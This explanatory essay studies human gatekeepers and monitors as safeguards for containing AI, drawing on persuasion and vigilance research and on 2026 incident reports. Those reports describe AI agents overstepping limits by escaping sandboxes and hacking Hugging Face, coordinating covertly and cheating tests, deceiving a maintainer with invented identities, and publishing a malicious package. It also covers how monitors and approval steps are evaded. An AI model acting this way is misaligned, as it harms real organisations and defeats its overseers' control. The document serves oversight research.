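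In May 2026 the researchers reported results from 120 participants. Half of their conversations were with an AI that had a hidden goal. In one scenario, it tried to get the participant to hire the weaker of two candidates. In others, it promoted a risky business plan or an investment fund with high fees for the broker. In the scenario most like containment, a coding assistant that was supposed to help build a website tried to get access to everything in the participant's home directory.

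Without a warden, the AI got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time. Some of these participants might have chosen badly on their own, but how many is unknown because the study had no group that decided without an AI. With a warden, the figure fell to 30.4%. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the business plan. It was only 19 points for hiring, which could be due to chance. The warden had trouble distinguishing an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses from an attempt to steer the decision. False alarms also did harm, because people with a warden followed an honest AI to the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often.

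The warden was an older and weaker model than the AI it watched, which is promising for anyone hoping to guard a more capable system. Wachowiak and colleagues explored this further in 14 simulated scenarios, with AI models in place of people. The adversary's success rate was 34.7% with no warden, 13.5% with a weak one, and 10.8% with one as capable as the adversary.

One of the simulated scenarios is a miniature AI-box game, in which a sandboxed AI asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. This scenario provides little evidence about human gatekeepers, because the operator was also an AI and the main results combine all 14 scenarios. In the scenarios that the researchers ran with both people and AI models, the models generally followed the warden's advice much more closely than the people did.

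The researchers also replaced the warden with an instruction telling the simulated targets to watch for manipulation and decline if they felt pressured. This worked quite well, although several of the wardens did better. Of the conditions in these studies, this one is the closest to telling a gatekeeper to resist, and repeating it with people would be useful.

A superintelligence could try to deceive the warden as well as the gatekeeper. The adversary's general instructions in this study didn't mention a warden, so the results don't show how well a warden would resist an AI trying to fool it. If the warden knows only what is said in the conversation, one false claim might convince both the warden and the gatekeeper, a common-cause failure. The adversary was only slightly more capable than the warden, yet it succeeded in three out of ten conversations.

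### From a changed opinion to an open box

Most people in these experiments were probably easier to persuade than a gatekeeper would be. They had no duty to refuse and little to lose, and nobody had trained them to resist. Someone who changes their mind about a policy in an online survey has no reason to see that as a failure.

Other differences made participants harder to persuade. The conversations lasted minutes, the AI usually knew little about the person, and it could only talk. A contained AI would have far longer and might also use threats. In 2026 an AI agent outside any experiment pressured a software maintainer. Nobody has measured how much any of these differences matter, so there is no sound way to convert the experimental results into a failure rate for gatekeepers.

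Average effects are also hard to apply to one person. Suppose 100 gatekeepers each start at 10 on a 100-point scale of willingness to release an AI, and each will release it if their score rises above 50. If the AI raises every score by 13 points, no one releases it. If it raises 20 scores by 65 points and leaves the rest unchanged, the average increase is still 13 points, but 20 gatekeepers release it.

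People seem to differ widely in how far an AI can persuade them. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people how far they agreed with a claim after every message from GPT-5. They sorted 84 of these records into two groups. In one group of 44, people moved an average of 4 points out of 100 towards the AI's position, while in the other 40 they moved an average of 44 points. The overall average of about 23 points describes both groups poorly. The sorting method would have produced two groups from any data, but the gap between these two is large.

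A laboratory would want gatekeepers from the group whose views barely changed. It would first have to identify them, and someone who holds firm on one subject may give way on another. Starting out opposed isn't enough. In Hackenburg's experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. But many of these people may have been only mildly opposed, and none had promised to stay opposed.

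A change of opinion also may not lead to a release. A gatekeeper might come to believe that the AI is safe and still refuse, because the rules require a colleague's agreement. Or a gatekeeper might take a bribe to release an AI they believe is dangerous. An opinion survey would not detect either case.

Researchers could test directly whether today's models can persuade people to release them. They could recruit several hundred people as gatekeepers, offer each a large payment for keeping an AI in its box, and give a leading model several days to persuade them to let it out. If none of 300 gatekeepers gave in, the failure rate for that model and that kind of gatekeeper would probably be below 1%. If some did, their transcripts could help train other gatekeepers.

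Existing experiments offer some support for a compulsory delay before release, which SoundLogic's change of mind also suggested. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. In the study that tracked opinions message by message, people whose opinions shifted a lot early on had often shifted partly back by the end of the conversation.

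A delay would work best if the AI couldn't talk to the gatekeeper during it. A laboratory would be more likely to require a short delay than one of five months, and these experiments didn't measure how much influence remains after only a day or a week.

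## Experiments on people who watch and approve

A reviewer or operator who has stopped looking closely can let harm through without being persuaded to. Psychologists began studying such lapses in attention with radar operators in the 1940s, and researchers now see signs of them in people who supervise AI agents. The evidence applies less to gatekeepers because, unlike reviewers, they can refuse everything.

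### Long watches

In the Second World War, British aircrews watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Research Council. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

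In an experiment Mackworth published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move one step around a blank dial every second and had to report when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or once every 100 movements, according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session, then declined more slowly. A 30-minute break restored it completely.

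Many later experiments found the same kind of decline, usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. Often the participants could still tell signals from non-signals as well as before, but they had learned that signals were rare, so they wanted stronger evidence before reporting one. After a quiet month, an operator with an emergency stop might likewise decide that an odd reading is probably nothing.

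The decline doesn't always happen. In some experiments, people monitored up to 36 sources for several hours and got little or no worse, although they missed signals throughout. Performance also holds steady on tasks that have become automatic through practice. But tasks become automatic only when the signal looks much the same each time, and a capable AI's misbehaviour might vary.

### Rare targets

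A reviewer can usually study a request for as long as they like, whereas a blip on a radar screen disappears. Radiologists and baggage screeners can also look at an image until they choose to move on, yet they still have trouble with rare targets.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in pictures of overlapping, see-through objects. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, people missed 30% and were much quicker to answer that there was no tool.

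Malicious requests to a reviewer might be rarer still. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in an airport security game. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 each appeared in less than 0.15% of searches. Players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity might not explain the whole difference.

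Professionals miss rare targets too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes a search for lesions in which rarity made no difference, even for novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Rarity may therefore matter most when a target is hard to distinguish from its surroundings, as a harmful request from a capable AI probably would be.

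People may miss rare targets because they give up the search sooner when they rarely find anything, or because their minds drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches with targets in 10% and in 50% of displays, and concluded that drifting attention is the main cause. A reviewer's expertise in the subject doesn't by itself prevent either problem.

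### When most alarms are false

The rarity of malicious requests would cause trouble even for a reviewer whose attention never drifted. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 10,000 requests are malicious, and that the reviewer catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The reviewer would flag 9 malicious requests and about 200 harmless ones.

The reviewer raises 9 true alarms, but also flags 2% of the 9,990 harmless requests, which adds about 200 false alarms. Only about 1 in 23 of the roughly 209 alarms is therefore real. False alarms outnumber true ones because there are 999 harmless requests for every malicious one.

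A reviewer has to investigate each alarm, and only one in 23 is real. If the alarms arrive in random order, there is roughly a 40% chance that the first 20 are all false. By then the reviewer will rightly expect the next one to be false too. This becomes dangerous when it leads them to investigate less carefully, because the real alarm may be the one that matters.

The reviewer may also start to flag fewer requests. Suppose they now wrongly flag only 0.5% of harmless requests but catch only 60% of malicious ones. Four malicious requests then get through instead of one. Yet the reviewer seems to have improved, because there are about 50 false alarms instead of 200, and 1 alarm in 9 is real. The team sees the time saved immediately, but the three extra malicious requests look like any other approved request until they do damage.

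### Leaning on the machine

People who get help from an automated system tend to check it too little. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on this in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They use "complacency" to mean monitoring an automated system less closely than the task requires. Automation bias means following the system's advice instead of looking for other evidence. A person with this bias may miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, or do what the machine recommends even when other information contradicts it.

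Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent about an automated task when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't fix it. Someone with three tasks will reasonably neglect the one a machine seems to be doing well, so a long record of success reduces checking. Similarly, after an AI gave students four correct answers in a row, they followed its fifth almost every time.

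In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation can make the human's position worse, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator to do the tasks nobody knew how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails. But operators who rarely control the plant by hand lose their skills through lack of practice. When they have to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

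Slides on a NASA training site describe the trade-off similarly, saying that the more a system automates, the greater the benefits when it works and the problems when it fails. The slides suggest showing operators more of how the automation works, so that they understand the situation when they have to step in.

Another of Bainbridge's points, made about the control computers of the early 1980s, applies even more strongly to a superintelligence. If people leave a decision to a computer because it can weigh more factors than they can, and faster, they can't check the decision by making it again themselves. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which Bainbridge thought was an impossible job for a human monitor.

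### Approving what AI agents do

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of these prompts, and said that "approval fatigue" leads them to pay less attention. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), it put the figure at 97%.

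A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. In the example with 10 malicious requests in 10,000, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. To find out whether reviewers are checking the requests, researchers have to know which ones should be refused.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. At the average rate, the reviewer in the example would stop one or two of the ten malicious requests instead of nine.

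The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing most of the prompts with a classifier, a program that decides whether to allow each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. An outside group would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on the exact figures, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be due to chance.

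Many users remove the barrier themselves. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off the permission prompts or told the tool to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. A company that counts its users as a safeguard may therefore be relying on people who stopped reviewing commands months ago.

### Reviewing code written by AI

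Reviewers can also run out of time. Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a pull request, which colleagues can read and comment on before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output using AI.

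By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total also grew, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and the share they covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

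The reviewers seem more likely to have been overloaded than to have gone easier on code because an AI wrote it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance.

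Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects. It would be especially poor at detecting sabotage, since developers can't undo a hidden flaw until they find it. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other firms may not see such large changes.

The evidence from public software projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026, covers AI projects from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a small number of prolific people probably caused it. The review rate for contributors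 the paper calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%. But it was only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any use of AI, so these contributors already got less review than others.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a human and an AI together were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than the project's core members. The pattern was reversed for purely human work, which makes more sense because a stranger's code usually deserves a closer look.

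### Fewer decisions and better ones

The most promising remedy is to ask people to make fewer, better-chosen decisions. Claude Code users refuse only 3% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. Some of these rejections are surely about taste or cost rather than safety, but they show that the same users can look critically at an AI's work when the question is worth their time.

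A filter can reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A fast check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one re-examines only what the fast check flagged. Anthropic measured the false-alarm rate on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions, and the miss rate on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The table applies those rates to the example of 10 malicious requests in 10,000.

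| Who raises the alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Malicious requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in the example | 9 | 200 | 1 in 23 | 1 |
| Same reviewer, flagging less | 6 | 50 | 1 in 9 | 4 |
| Classifier, fast check only | 9.3 | 849 | 1 in 92 | 0.7 |
| Classifier, both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 1 in 6 | 1.7 |

A person who saw only the alarms left after both stages would have about 48 cases to consider instead of 10,000. One in six would be real, so the person would have good reason to take each one seriously. However, no human would see the requests that the classifier wrongly allows. The miss rate is also uncertain, because 52 cases is a small sample and the agent in them was trying to help its user. A malicious AI might be harder to catch. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

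The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. A laboratory could give human reviewers the same protection, at least for a first judgement, by showing them the proposed action without the AI's arguments for it. The reviewers would lose some useful context and would need to know enough to understand the action unaided.

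### Planted test cases

Airport scanners in many countries already project an occasional fake gun or bomb into the image of a real bag, and screeners who spot it get immediate feedback. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar idea on 102 students who were looking for a letter T among misshapen Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. In one version of the experiment, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays, all containing a T, with 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback after each extra display. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no noticeable rise in false alarms.

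The test cases seem to work by making targets feel more common. In the example, adding 100 planted requests to the 10,000 would produce about 90 more correct alarms, raising the share of alarms that are correct from one in 23 to roughly one in three.

But the planted cases have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two different letters, the test cases helped mainly with the letter that appeared in them more often. A laboratory can plant copies of known attacks but not an attack that only a superintelligence would think of. Practice on known attacks might even draw a reviewer's attention away from a new one.

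Forcing people to wait before they answer did not remove the problem with rare targets, and neither did showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at yet. A pop-up that makes a reviewer wait ten seconds before clicking "approve" may therefore achieve little. Motivation does seem to help. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports an improvement in rare-target search, and Mackworth's participants did sharply better after a telephone message urging them to try harder.

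### Rotation and a second reviewer

Mackworth's experiment is still the best evidence for rotation, since a half-hour break restored his participants' original performance. Anthropic's testers also got worse as they reviewed more prompts, which suggests that a fresh reviewer would do better, though the study didn't test breaks. Even fresh testers refused the dangerous command only about 17% of the time, so with rotation alone, most would still have approved it.

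A related idea is to give people back some of the machine's work. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. It would also give operators some of the practice that Bainbridge said they lacked. For AI-written code, engineers might write part of each project themselves. This approach becomes impractical once the machine does work that no human can do.

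The evidence for a second reviewer is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which two searchers reduced the problem with rare targets and another in which they didn't, and they warn that doubling the staff may be too expensive. A second reviewer also adds little if both reviewers are bad at the job. If each catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and their failures are independent, together they catch about 25%.

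Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of that independence for a human paired with its classifier. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 commands. If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught only 6. Adding a human to the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Some commands were probably harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous, a common-cause failure that weakens layered barriers. To gain more from a second reviewer, a laboratory would have to give them different information or a different task, such as checking what a program did after someone else had read its code.

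### Rules that require a human

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in public decisions. Drawing on research like this, he argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies can also do harm. In his view, an agency can justify adopting a faulty system by pointing to the human in charge. When the system makes a mistake, the blame can then fall on the official who approved its output instead of on the people who chose or built it.

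Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, before the public comments on the plan. He doesn't want them simply to remove the human.

A defender of oversight rules can reply that a poor safeguard is better than none, since a reviewer who refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands still stops some of them. But this holds only if nobody takes more risk because the reviewer is there. If an agency accepts a system that makes 16% more dangerous requests because someone is reviewing them, the benefit is gone. The experiments on reviewers don't show whether agencies react this way.

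A better reply is that the failures depend heavily on how an organisation arranges the work. The difference between prompts and plans in Claude Code and the experiments with planted test cases both suggest this. A rule could require reviewers to catch a certain share of planted test cases, instead of only requiring that a person be present. Green could accept that, since it is close to what he proposes. His objection is also weaker where human review is one of several safeguards, because approval of the whole system then doesn't depend on one person's attention.

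Green's objection is strongest against a last barrier. To meet his standard, a laboratory would have to show that its reviewer can recognise harmful requests from a superintelligence. As with any other barrier, the laboratory has no equally capable attacker to test it against.

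## Incident reports from 2026

In July 2026, an AI agent pressed an open-source project to accept malicious code. The project's maintainer, who reviews changes and decides which ones go into the software, refused it. This is the closest real case of one person acting as the last barrier against an AI. The maintainer faced an agent that was working to win approval, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment had to notice one dangerous command among many routine ones.

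### The maintainer who refused

The agent was being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into to find a protected piece of data. They ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. They gave the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do without them.

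In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined. The runs weren't independent trials, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts and files it had left behind.

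The activity began on 25 July. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent researched the people who maintained a real project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It submitted a change containing malicious code, then invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve it. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the change.

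The agent also sent messages and files directly to people to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. One member of the public became suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment built for the purpose.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The agent had been targeting real people for up to three days before anyone at AISI knew.

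AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that several cases came close. In its view, avoiding harm in those cases depended on "human vigilance", and there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The maintainer was not quite a last barrier. If the code had been merged, the project's users might still have caught it, and AISI's alert would probably have come anyway, since the agent's network traffic triggered it. The maintainer also had advantages over a gatekeeper in the AI-box game. The project didn't need the code, so it lost almost nothing by refusing it. There was no time limit, and other people could see the proposal and object to it, which is help the game's rules forbid. A laboratory that depended on an AI for much of its research would lose far more with each refusal.

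Similar pressure from human attackers has worked before. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust before planting it. During that time, other accounts, probably fake, complained that the maintainer was too slow and urged him to share control. AISI's agent had about three days, and one that worked over a longer period might have done better.

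One refusal is also weak evidence of how often maintainers refuse. Even if they approved such code 19 times out of 20, a single case would still have a one in 20 chance of ending in refusal.

AISI notes that no agent escaped from a sandbox, because internet access had deliberately been left open, and that none tried to break into AISI's other systems. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. This mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

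AISI also can't say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it took the situation for fiction, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. This uncertainty matters a great deal for judging whether Mythos 5 would knowingly deceive people, but less for judging the maintainer, who had to deal with the same code and invented supporters either way.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

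In the same month, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of what is known comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published in August. Two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

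The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the agents without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products.

OpenAI relied on a sandbox for each agent and on network controls that blocked direct connections to the internet. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI also gave them an internal package service that fetched it for them. Many supposedly separate agents shared this service, which made it a single point of failure, since an agent that could misuse it could reach both the internet and the other agents.

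The trouble started more than two months before the break-in:

- **8 May:** An agent in training can't reach files that its task requires. It tries to get to the internet through the package service and fails.
- **26 May:** Agents succeed. At around this time, an internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and notices some forbidden internet access.
- **26 June:** Agents gain administrator control of the service.
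- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that they don't need to stop the test.
- **4 and 5 July:** Heavy use by the agents makes the service crash. Responders discover the takeover, shut the service down and start to rebuild it with some of the weaknesses fixed.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes its cyber tests.
- **8 July:** Agents reach the internet again, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.
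- **11 July:** Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers for the first time.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face cuts off their access.
- **19 July:** Agents break further into OpenAI's own systems, and monitoring raises an alert.
- **20 July:** OpenAI stops the test and realises that its agents probably attacked Hugging Face.

According to METR, about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages through the package service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

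Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. In OpenAI's internal tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the work. They didn't simply submit these answers, because they believed the automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

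METR believes OpenAI had never set up that check, which would mean that hundreds of agents attacked another company to get around a barrier that didn't exist. The supposed check was an accidental version of the dummy release button that some players of the AI-box game have proposed. Believing in it kept agents from handing in false answers, but also gave them a reason to break into real systems.

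Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company didn't know whose agent it was. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

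OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It linked the attack to the agents only on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored. This was twelve days after the agents got back onto the internet. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords and keys after its own investigation.

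It is unclear how much Hugging Face's defences did to end the attack. METR found that many agents' runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators it had identified. It doesn't know why. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, partly because the agents weren't finding anything useful about the scorer. Hugging Face cut the agents off the next day, after the attack had already lost those coordinators.

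Stopping the model altogether took longer. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving this family of models, but they later found another copy still in use and shut it down on 29 July. To stop a system completely, an operator has to know where every copy is running.

The alert of 27 June is the clearest failure by people in this case. Monitoring had worked, and responders had correctly traced the activity to the agents two weeks before the first commands ran at Hugging Face, but staff advised letting the test continue. A test of hacking ability will set off alarms about hacking, so this one was probably easy to explain away. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

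OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight, and it assumes that the team would have acted on the alert, which the team on duty in June did not do.

METR's report can't settle that question, because OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident were outside the investigation's scope. The account of who noticed what at OpenAI therefore comes mostly from OpenAI. METR also had over a thousand very long transcripts to read in six days, so it used AI agents for much of the reading, and they made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time.

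### A missing barrier at Anthropic

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total.

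Anthropic had relied on Irregular, an outside company that helps it run such tests, to provide an isolated test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet, so Claude could reach real systems without breaking through a barrier. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, so at first it assumed the real systems it found were part of the exercise.

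The three incidents involved three models, which reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. In four runs, it gained access to passwords and other credentials and to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

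Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, a public library for the programming language Python. It had reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them was a security company's automatic scanner, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. PyPI's security software removed the package without human help.

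An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped without anyone telling it to.

In this last case, the AI stopped because of its own judgement about what it should do, not because a person or a technical barrier stopped it. Containment is supposed to make that judgement unnecessary. Anthropic finds it encouraging that its newest model behaved best, but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that weren't a controlled comparison.

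The earliest incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, until the review. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the intrusions. But once staff started looking, they found signs of the problem and stopped all cyber tests on the first day, and they had identified all three incidents by the next.

Anthropic's count of six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, far below AISI's ten in 122. The two figures measure different things, because AISI gave every agent internet access, while Anthropic's count includes many runs in which the isolation may have worked. Neither figure shows how often a known barrier fails against a determined attacker.

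OpenAI has disclosed that its models also reached the internet during tests at Irregular that were supposed to be isolated. Two competing companies had relied on the same contractor to contain their models. Whether or not the same fault was responsible, sharing a contractor makes a common-cause failure possible across companies that otherwise share very little.

### OpenAI's incident of 20 September

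Two months after the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions. This time the harm seems to have been slight, and monitoring detected the breach quickly. The agent was in training, and its task was to find information about the writer of a blog post. It was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes what happened next, based on OpenAI's account. When its search tool returned unrelated results, the agent tried more direct routes to the internet, but the filters blocked them. It then found a gap in the filters that let it send questions to a public chatbot. After the chatbot correctly answered a test question about the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and four asked for ways to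 get wider web access.

Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). An automatic shutdown then failed to end the run. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI says the delay happened because the failure of the automatic shutdown caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped. The two layers of protection were therefore not independent. A person was supposed to act if the automatic shutdown didn't, but automation bias may have led people to take its inaction as a sign that nothing needed stopping.

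A delay of two and a half hours might not matter when an agent is asking a chatbot for clues, but in July, agents took less than 13 hours to spread from one machine at Hugging Face to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. A similar delay would have given them about a fifth of that time.

OpenAI's argument that the training was safe had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. OpenAI abandoned training that model. It also paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

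### Comparing people and machines

The table compares the incidents. It divides Anthropic's disclosure into three because they ended in different ways.

| Incident | Barrier relied on | Who or what noticed | How long it took | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in AISI's test | No technical barrier around internet use; in effect, the maintainer's review | The maintainer; separately, AISI's monitoring | Up to three days before AISI knew | The maintainer refused; AISI's staff ended all runs within an hour of the alert |
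| Hugging Face | Sandboxes, network controls and a shared package service | Hugging Face; OpenAI's monitoring gave earlier warnings | OpenAI made the connection 12 days after agents regained internet access | Many runs ended for unknown reasons; Hugging Face then cut off access |
| Anthropic: company database | Isolation that didn't exist | Anthropic's staff, in a later review | Weeks or months | Nobody is known to have intervened |
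| Anthropic: malicious package | Isolation that didn't exist | PyPI's security software; later, Anthropic's staff | About an hour for PyPI, much longer for Anthropic | PyPI's software removed the package |
| Anthropic: company application | Isolation that didn't exist | The model itself; later, Anthropic's staff | Late in the run for the model, much longer for Anthropic | The model stopped by itself |
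| OpenAI, 20 September | Network filter and automatic shutdown | OpenAI's monitoring | 15 minutes | Staff stopped the run by hand, about two and a half hours after acknowledging the alert |

These incidents may seem to show that people succeeded where technical safeguards failed. The maintainer refused a capable and deceptive agent, while sandboxes and filters failed at a leading AI company. AISI's remark about human vigilance seems to support this reading, as does the fact that a person finally stopped the run in September.

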